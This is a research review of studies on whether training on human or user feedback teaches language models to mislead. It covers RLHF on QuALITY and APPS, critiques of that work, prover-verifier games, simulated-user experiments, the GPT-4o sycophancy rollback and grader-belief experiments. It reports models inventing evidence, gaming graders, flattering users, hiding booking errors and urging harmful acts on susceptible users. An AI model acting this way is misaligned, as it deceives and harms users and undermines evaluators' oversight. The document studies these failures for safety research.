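If people fall for a certain kind of argument, a reward model fitted to their judgments may favour it too. A language model that learns to exploit $R^{\text{train}}$ might then also exploit $R^{\text{human}}$, even though no person scored its answers during training. This doesn't always happen, and it didn't with Stiennon and colleagues' over-trained summaries.

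Testing the hypothesis requires tasks with known answers, and Wen and colleagues used two. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two answers to each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

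They used two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs. Each model first learned to imitate good examples and then went through reinforcement learning with one of these rewards:

- **General reward model (questions).** This model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors say which of two models answered them better.
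- **Task-specific reward model (questions).** This one learned from people's verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions with supporting arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a study of debate.
- **Simple tests (programs).** There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests for it, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

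The reward for programs matched evaluators' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between actual correctness and those verdicts was only 0.49.

To measure $R^{\text{human}}$, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers about passages, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The first group had three minutes for each answer and could read the passage. The second had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether the model had produced an output before or after reinforcement learning.

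### More approval without more correct answers

In all three set-ups, evaluators approved of more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. Wen and colleagues also measured the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. They calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates covered the same questions.

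| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

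Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Reduced effort does not explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes on passages written before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds against 540) and tried slightly more tests. The programming result has the weakest statistical support, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

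### What made the wrong answers convincing

Wen and colleagues compared the outputs with the reasons that evaluators gave for their verdicts. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after the training, but its earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. One question asked what would happen if funds moved towards open-access journals. The trained model wrongly argued that publishers would earn more, and supported this with made-up quotations full of figures about the British and American economies. The evaluator agreed and mentioned the statistics.

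The trained model also argued more consistently. Before reinforcement learning, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Afterwards it defended the same answer throughout, and its faulty inferences about causes were harder to spot.

Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first. One evaluator was certain that a program was correct after it passed four such tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading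 past the end of a list.

### Rewarding correctness instead

To test whether reinforcement learning makes models more misleading whatever the reward, Wen and colleagues trained both models again with $R^*$ as the reward. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards, so the increase in misleading outputs depended on the reward. Nothing in the reward depended on the arguments about passages, so these were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. With the programs, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

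But rewarding correctness doesn't always keep outputs easy to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an OpenAI model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training much of its writing was unintelligible. As a result, contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes. Outputs can become harder to evaluate even when training doesn't reward the model for convincing anyone, which is a reason to look at the false positive rate as well as the overall error rate.

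Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the misleading programs. MacDiarmid and colleagues had built one for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Their probe scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with simple tests, even after Wen and colleagues tried to improve the probe.

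This failure shows why detectors should not be tested only on models with planted faults. It provides little evidence about goals. A sleeper agent has learned two distinct modes of behaviour that a probe can tell apart, but a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a faulty program may not represent the fault.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that flaws in the set-up may have caused much of the effect. When they reproduced the automated part of the experiment, the training reward rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original. But the models they trained each gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The checkpoint Wen and colleagues released from before reinforcement learning already chose B 88.5% of the time.

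The reason was in the code, which cut each story to at most 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can read only 4,096 tokens, but the limit could have been much higher. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer its question, and about 86 to 88% failed this check. A model that got every question right for the stories that passed, and guessed on the rest, would be right only about 57% of the time.

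The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. For most questions, then, the model was guessing and the reward model could not check its answer, so training could teach it little except how to write a plausible defence of a guess.

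Chandna and colleagues consider both problems major bugs and complain that the paper mentions neither. This is not quite fair about the reward model, because an appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs and the story is not among them. But the main text does not indicate that the story was left out.

The code also shortened the programming problems, though less severely. About 30 to 35% of prompts lost part of the problem description, and the model could write at most 384 tokens. Because a longer program could run out of space, this limit favors dense code, which might explain some of the programs that evaluators found hard to read.

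### What happened with the full stories

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that could handle much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

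Because they had changed several things at once, they also ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but again gave the model shortened stories and the reward model no story.

| Stories | Model and prompts | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened or missing | Llama 2, original prompts | Slipped from about 52% to about 50% |
| Shortened or missing | Llama 3.1, revised prompts | Stayed close to chance, but did not fall |
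| Complete | Llama 3.1, revised prompts | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| Complete | Llama 2, original prompts | Not tried (Llama 2 cannot read most of the stories) |

The second and third rows show that access to the story made a large difference. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training on approval taught the model to be right more often.

The critics write that the reward hacking in the original was entirely due to the missing text, but in the run in the second row, the text was still missing and accuracy no longer fell. Either the newer model or the new prompts were enough to stop the decline. Chandna and colleagues did not find out which, though they reasonably argue that the original result is fragile in either case.

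The rerun also covered only one of the three set-ups, and each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days, which left no budget for more. It had no human evaluators either. Chandna and colleagues reason that a model must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so the disappearance of reward hacking counts against the original claim. But higher accuracy does not imply a lower false positive rate. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and training may also have made those more convincing. Only a new study with human evaluators could test this, and none seems to have appeared yet.

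### The reply, and what survives

The version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They describe the flaws in their reward models as deliberate, meant to imitate flawed human supervision. They argue that people with little time cannot check a long text either, and that judges in earlier studies of debate did not see the full text. Many developers also truncate texts to save computation, they say, as does popular training software. They say they did not intend the effect on people, and that they did not prompt the model to mislead anyone, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward it for deceiving people. They add that intention is a matter of degree.

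This is partly persuasive, because raters often judge claims they cannot check, and a reward model without the story is a crude imitation of such a rater. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the earlier debate studies had help, such as a tool that verified quotations, so debaters could not invent them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could also consult the passage, but the reward model could not.

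The reply is a weaker justification for withholding most of the story from the model in training. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would be unlikely to make seven in eight of those questions unanswerable, even if shortened texts are common.

In the experiment with the general reward model, the trained model's wrong answers did convince more people, and that measurement still stands. But the reruns undermine the claim that this resulted from standard practice. The experiment shows what happens when neither the model nor its grader has access to the facts, which also happens outside the laboratory, for example when someone asks about private documents or future events.

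Nobody has rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model. Its results are probably no more reliable, because that reward model did not have access to the story during training or when scoring answers.

The programming result is better supported. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened prompts explained most of it. The control run, which rewarded full correctness, probably had the same length limits. If so, those limits alone cannot explain why one reward made evaluators worse at judging programs and the other did not. The main reason for caution is that the reward used only the two easiest tests for each problem, which developers with 34 tests would not normally do.

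Neither side disputes that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues accept that this has already happened in products trained on their users' feedback, but they question how strong the effect is when paid annotators supply the ratings.

### Models trained to persuade

In other experiments, researchers explicitly rewarded models for persuasion. These experiments show what a model learns when its only task is to convince a judge, but they cannot show that misleading behaviour arises unintentionally.

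Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B as a "consultant". It read a QuALITY story and argued for the answer it was assigned, which was wrong half the time. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the consultant's arguments and its quotations from the story. The consultant's reward increased with the judge's confidence in the assigned answer.

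The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before this training and 50% afterwards (another passage of the paper gives 52%), but was no better at picking the right answer. These figures allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate. Let $p_c$ be how often the judge accepts a right answer and $p_w$ how often it accepts a wrong one. With half the assignments wrong,

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{p_c + p_w}{2}, \qquad \text{judge's accuracy} = \frac{p_c + (1-p_w)}{2}$$

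The judge's accuracy averaged 68% over training. If it was 68% at both the start and the end, the judge's rate of accepting the consultant's answer rose from 18% to 32% when the answer was wrong ($p_w$) and from 54% to 68% when it was right ($p_c$). In that case, the consultant's persuasiveness rose by 14 percentage points whether its answer was right or wrong.

During training, the consultant quoted the story less (though the trend was barely significant) and repeated itself more. By the end, 98% of the material quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Its new skill also transferred poorly to another judge. When an untrained GPT-4o judged consultants from different stages of training, their win rates correlated at only 0.51 with those from the original judge. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the consultant had learned the original judge's particular weaknesses.

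They also trained models to debate, with two copies defending opposite answers. These debaters learned to quote nearly twice as much of the story. Their win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, and the original judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. An opponent thus changes which arguments training favours, although the judge seemed to benefit more from seeing the debaters' evidence for both answers than from their rebuttals. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training with AI judges and reports less reward hacking.

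Kirchner and colleagues went further and rewarded wrong answers. They trained one model from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to mathematics problems, while a much smaller model, the verifier, rated how convincing the solutions were. Depending on the prompt, the larger model played either a "helpful prover", rewarded for correct solutions that were rated highly, or a "sneaky prover", rewarded for wrong solutions that were rated highly. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a set of solutions that included the sneaky prover's latest.

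In each round, the sneaky prover eventually produced wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. This took longer as the verifiers improved. Early wrong solutions contained several obvious errors, while later ones might contain a single subtle one, such as mistranslating a sentence into an equation. People also became worse at spotting the errors from one round to the next, although no person had taken part in the training. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

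One of their variations resembles RLHF more closely. The model had no assigned role, and its reward was the verifier's score. Training continued until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, and by then it was mostly producing wrong answers that the verifier scored highly. But people's accuracy in judging its solutions did not differ significantly between rounds, though this was also a pilot study with flaws. Whether exploiting a grader also helps a model fool people may depend on whether people share the grader's weaknesses.

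### Convincing text without an aim to convince

The title of Wen and colleagues' paper describes models as learning "to mislead humans", which could mean either that their outputs have this effect or that the models are trying to mislead. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that many studies describing models in such human terms need better evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. Here, the evidence that the outputs mislead evaluators is much stronger than the evidence that the models aim to mislead them.

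During reinforcement learning, the models' scores came from a frozen reward model or from two tests. The human evaluators took part only after training had ended, so the models could not have learned from their reactions. The models learned to write outputs that scored well, and some of these outputs also misled the evaluators.

Selection alone can do this. Suppose that evaluators would accept a share $a$ of a model's wrong answers, and that training makes those answers $w$ times as likely relative to the wrong answers that evaluators would reject. The new false positive rate $a'$ then follows from

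$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = w\,\frac{a}{1-a}$$

An increase from 46.7% to 70.2% requires a $w$ of about 2.7, and so does the increase with the task-specific reward model. The programming result requires about 2.2. So training only had to make the convincing kinds of wrong answer two or three times as likely relative to the others. An update rule that favours high-scoring text can produce a shift of this size in a model that represents no reader at all. (Lang and colleagues' simulated agents, which showed deceptive inflation by following a table of numbers, are an extreme case.)

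The programming task makes this especially clear because the grader was a script, which had no beliefs. Training rewarded programs that gave the right output on two simple inputs. People later accepted the programs largely because they also worked on the simple inputs those people tried. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. It may equally have learned coding habits that handle simple cases and neglect hard ones, which would pass most simple tests no matter who wrote them. The script only ran the code, so it could not reward a program for being difficult to read, and the tangled style must have been a by-product of something else.

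The reward models for the questions, by contrast, reflected people's choices, so fake statistics and consistent arguments may have scored well because they resembled arguments that had convinced people before. The model may still have learned only to prefer confident arguments with many quotations, and nothing in the experiment distinguishes this from trying to convince a reader.

The habit of giving the same letter also counts against a sophisticated aim, at least in the models that Chandna and colleagues trained. These models gave a fixed answer and wrote something plausible to support it, rather than working out the truth and then hiding it. Shkolnikov counts a system as deceptive only if it misrepresents information it has. By that standard, a model that cannot know the right answer is not deceiving anyone about which answer is right, though it may still misrepresent its evidence when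 it makes up a quotation.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It introduces a "Bullshit Index" that measures a model's indifference to truth, and distinguishes four forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. In tests that included 2,400 scenarios for 100 AI assistants, RLHF made bullshit significantly worse. Prompting models to reason step by step before answering increased some forms, notably empty rhetoric and paltering.

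This is evidence, independent of Wen and colleagues' code, that training on approval can weaken the link between what a model says and what is true. But indifference to truth fits several possible results of training, including a fixed preference for impressive prose and a goal of impressing the reader. An index of indifference to truth doesn't measure whether a model has the aim of Frankfurt's bullshitter, which is to make a certain impression on his audience.

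Among these systems, the sneaky prover comes closest to having a goal about an evaluator. The same network could often solve the problems correctly when prompted to play the helpful role, so its mistakes in the sneaky role were probably not just due to ignorance. But it might have learned a rule for that role, such as to write a clean solution with one small error in the set-up. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test whether, without further training, it would change its method for a verifier with different weaknesses, or whether it would still hide its errors if it knew the verifier accepted everything. Even a positive result would show only that training can instil such a goal, not that ordinary ratings do, because they deliberately rewarded convincing wrong answers.

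## What do models learn when the users they talk to supply the ratings?

When users rate a chatbot's replies to their own messages, they are judging replies that affect them personally, which paid annotators seldom do. A man who suspects his colleagues of plotting against him may feel understood if the chatbot agrees, and give the reply a thumbs-up. The reply may also make him more certain of the plot, and that certainty could affect what he writes next and how he rates the response.

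The user's messages also give the model clues about him, and some products add notes from earlier conversations. As Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out, training on annotators' ratings generally favours only tricks that work on annotators as a group, whereas training on users' ratings can favour tricks that work on one kind of person. (Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they reveal something about themselves as they do so.)

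Developers still have reason to want these ratings, because they are free, reflect how satisfied customers are, and may help a model suit its replies to each person.

### Four simulated products

Williams and colleagues had language models play the users, because experimenting on real users would have been expensive and, given the topics involved, ethically difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and a second model (Llama 3 8B or GPT-4o-mini) played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The chatbot in training was a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been through safety training.

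Products mostly collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers rather than comparisons between answers, so the researchers used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from answers individually marked as good or bad. In each round, the current chatbot held a batch of conversations. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and KTO trained the chatbot to give more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. The updated chatbot then held the next batch.

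| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Support for the plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | Replies that mention no error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
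| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | The user's question gives away a political leaning | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

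The booking task resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the agent that hides error messages, except that here a language model learned to hide them. The setup made this easier, because the chatbot's instructions stated that users could not see errors and would not know about one unless the chatbot mentioned it. The tool also failed every time, which gave the chatbot far more practice at concealment than a working product would.

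In the advice setting, the chatbot's first reply affects whether the user tries smoking, and the user's experience affects the next rating. Training used the average rating over both replies, so it could reward the first reply for what happened afterwards. The set-up is artificial, because users who took the risk always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the chatbot did not become much more harmful than in conversations of one or two turns. Their results therefore provide little evidence about influence that builds up slowly.

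### When one user in fifty rewards bad advice

Most people who tell a therapist about a gambling problem probably don't want encouragement to gamble. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups, and only users in the first, whom they call "gameable", gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot received notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when gameable users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while still giving the other 98% sensible advice.

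Flattering every user could not have produced this result. If a reply earns 1 point when it suits the user and 0 when it doesn't, a chatbot that encouraged everyone would average 0.02, one that cautioned everyone would average 0.98, and one that told the two groups apart would average 1. Learning to write warm, supportive prose for everyone would have made the chatbot worse with nearly all its users. Its behaviour must depend on something about the person it is talking to, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a fixed preference over outputs than a general rise in agreeableness would be.

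But the chatbot could have learned to target gullible users without understanding gullibility. In a follow-up, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users owned things like a lucky red armband, and the others owned things like a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target the gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained chatbot more cautious at first, so it took longer to find replies that earned high ratings. Liking red has nothing to do with how easily someone is persuaded, so a rule that links the chatbot's replies to a trait of the rater is enough to explain the behaviour.

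The way the researchers produced the ratings further weakens the case that the chatbot learned a goal about users' beliefs. In the overspending scenarios, for example, they told the model playing a gameable user that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". For other users, they told it the opposite. A gameable user's rating did not depend on whether the reply changed the user's mind, so this experiment rewarded the chatbot for matching a preference the user already had. The booking experiment comes closer to rewarding an effect on belief, because users gave poor ratings when they learned of an error and better ones when they did not.

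Two other findings are harder to explain with one simple cue. In one, gameable users and other users began with identical messages and notes, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they responded. When there were equal numbers of both, it gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. In the other, a chatbot trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings. A rule about smoking or gambling would not cover bookings, so training had apparently taught it something broader, perhaps to tell users whatever would please them.

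How well such targeting would work outside a simulation depends on how much users reveal. Let $p$ be the chance that a user is gameable, $g$ the rating a gameable user adds for encouragement, and $h$ the rating any other user takes away for it. Encouragement pays on average when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{h}{g}$$

If 2% of users are gameable, the odds that an unknown user is gameable are 1 to 49. When $g$ equals $h$, acting on a clue increases the expected reward only if the clue is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The notes in the main experiment were designed to meet this condition, but real users rarely reveal their weaknesses so clearly. A chatbot trained on their ratings might target fewer people or misjudge more of them.

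### How the trained chatbot justified its advice

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write its reasoning in a private scratchpad before it replied. They told it to state its goals, ask itself why it had them, and keep asking until it reached the root of its motivation.

In one example, an exhausted restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked a chatbot whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes described him as overdependent on the chatbot, it reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job and that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back to therapy, and it told him to take the drug. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it reasoned about the harm his addiction had already done and suggested exercise or meditation.

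The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Very occasionally it gave a more sinister motive, such as keeping control over the user's life. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The chatbot still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts, though in one of these it misread the notes to mean that he would die without the drug.

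The published examples don't mention ratings. Taken at face value, they would be evidence that the chatbot had some aim concerning the user rather than a goal about the rating. But the researchers had not used scratchpads in training, and they warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They call what they saw "motivated reasoning", because training had rewarded the advice and the chatbot then found reasons for it. The instructions also required the chatbot to give a motive, whether or not it had one.

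The booking chatbot's scratchpad contains the clearest reference to a user's state of mind. Before training, the chatbot planned to apologise for the error. Afterwards, it planned to leave the error out so that the user would feel more confident about a trip to Bali. A model with a goal about the user's beliefs might write this, although the booking instructions already stated that saying nothing would keep the user from knowing about the error.

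### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when this data made up as much as three quarters of the total, but it did improve the chatbots' scores on safety tests. Even without this data, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the problem. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Such tests are likely to miss behaviour that depends on a cue, because they are unlikely to contain that cue.

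The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, filtering removed most of the clearly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

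In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who drops the plan never finds out that the booking failed. The filter missed much of this, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

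After the filter blocked one way of keeping users unaware of the error, training produced another with much the same effect on what they knew. This took many rounds of updates, so it does not show that the finished chatbot would get around a new obstacle without further training.

### Winning over a crowd

Advertisers and politicians often address many people at once, so they can't adjust their words to each listener. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 readers with different life stories, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

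One training method had the model imitate whichever version most readers chose. A second method also trained it to predict each reader's thoughts about the two versions. Both methods made the models more popular, with average win rates of 53 to 55% against the untrained models. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training, after imitation alone, and after training that also included the readers' thoughts.

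| Type of harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 → 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.4 / 2.6 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 → 7.0 / 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 / 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 30.0 / 29.9 | 23.0 → 24.5 / 25.0 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7 → 4.0 / 4.8 | 7.8 → 6.6 / 5.5 |

Most rates rose, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not give the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing that, according to the source article, had killed at least 78.

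The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it is. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while Llama's rate fell. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in win rate misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before. The election figures combine a Llama model's gain in votes with a Qwen model's increases in disinformation and populism.

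The results also depended on who the simulated readers were. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by characteristics such as age, education and income instead of life stories. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased by almost a fifth on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. One result carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers may know enough to penalise invented details.

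A general preference for vivid, specific claims would explain these results, because each message had to please the majority of a crowd. The training on readers' thoughts is more relevant to the question of goals, since it gives a model direct practice at predicting what people will think of a text. This training raised win rates by less than one percentage point on average. It may have helped the models choose words for their effect on readers, but El and Zou suggest the models may simply have picked up stylistic cues.

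### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on May 2 with more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. (The first account describes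 thumbs ratings as a regular part of OpenAI's training, so the novelty may have lain in how the company used them.)

In this rare case, a developer has confirmed that real users' ratings were part of the reward for a widely used model, which then became more sycophantic. The case is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the model singled out susceptible users. They are consistent with a general shift towards supportive replies, although OpenAI did notice that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases.

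OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update's training had begun to reward, so a model that had learned to please users at their own expense would probably pass. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because the trial users had responded well.

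Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try models early. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That last change could reduce the reward for flattery that users later regret, but it might also reward lasting influence over what users think.

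### How Claude's users rate conversations that could mislead them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. An automated tool, which classifies conversations without showing them to researchers, searched for ones that could give users false beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgements with Claude's, or lead them to act against their values. The study calls this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do.

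The most common kind of severe case, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

The researchers then looked at conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. These ratings came from real people, unlike those of the simulated users, whom researchers had told to reward bad advice. Still, people who leave feedback may differ from those who don't, and the higher approval rate does not show that users liked the distortion itself. Sharma and colleagues note that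 the higher rate may reflect a robust human desire to defer.

Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". An immediate thumbs-up can miss this kind of regret. According to The Decoder, the pattern of higher ratings also reversed in some cases.

These ratings are evidence of what users reward, not of what Anthropic trained Claude to do. The study does not show that thumbs-ups from Claude.ai caused any of the behaviour it describes. Risky conversations became more common in the feedback data, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the researchers do not attribute the rise to those models, because the mix of people leaving feedback, or their trust in AI, may have changed.

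To find out what training might reward, the researchers also examined a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. A language model trained with this reward model could therefore learn some of the behaviour that users rate highly, even without training on user ratings.

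## Do models act on what they believe a grader rewards?

Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to give bad advice only to users who would reward it, but it could have done this by following a rule about cues in their notes. To find out whether a model acts on its beliefs about a rater, an experimenter can change those beliefs, keep the task the same, and see whether the model behaves differently. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ran a test like this in July 2026. The raters were automated graders that score a model's code during training.

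### Why a prompt is not enough

The easiest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to state the new belief in the prompt. For example, a note under a programming question could state that the grader rewards double quotation marks while users prefer single ones. Højmark and colleagues warn that the model may not believe such an odd claim, and that a capable model may recognise the note as a test and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

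They tried the method anyway, and the results were unstable. When the note was in the user's part of the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned towards the grader's style by 19 to 40 percentage points, depending on whose preference conflicted with the grader's. When they added one line labelling the task a "subtle bug", GPT-5.5 leaned slightly the other way. In one transcript, it wrote that the grader's stated preference might be a trap to see if it would choose the grade over OpenAI.

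### Instilling a belief with invented documents

The team therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which changes a model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents. The researchers first describe a fictional world, for example one in which OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. A language model extracts individual facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers. The model under study then learns to predict the text of these documents, as it did with ordinary text in pretraining.

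In one document, the script of a screencast, solutions that use list comprehensions have a 96% pass rate on code-quality checks. In another, the transcript of a company meeting, a speaker quotes OpenAI's chief executive as calling double quotation marks "a commitment". The documents are meant to teach the model only what somebody wants. None is meant to show an AI model adopting the favoured style, because the model being trained might then simply imitate that behaviour.

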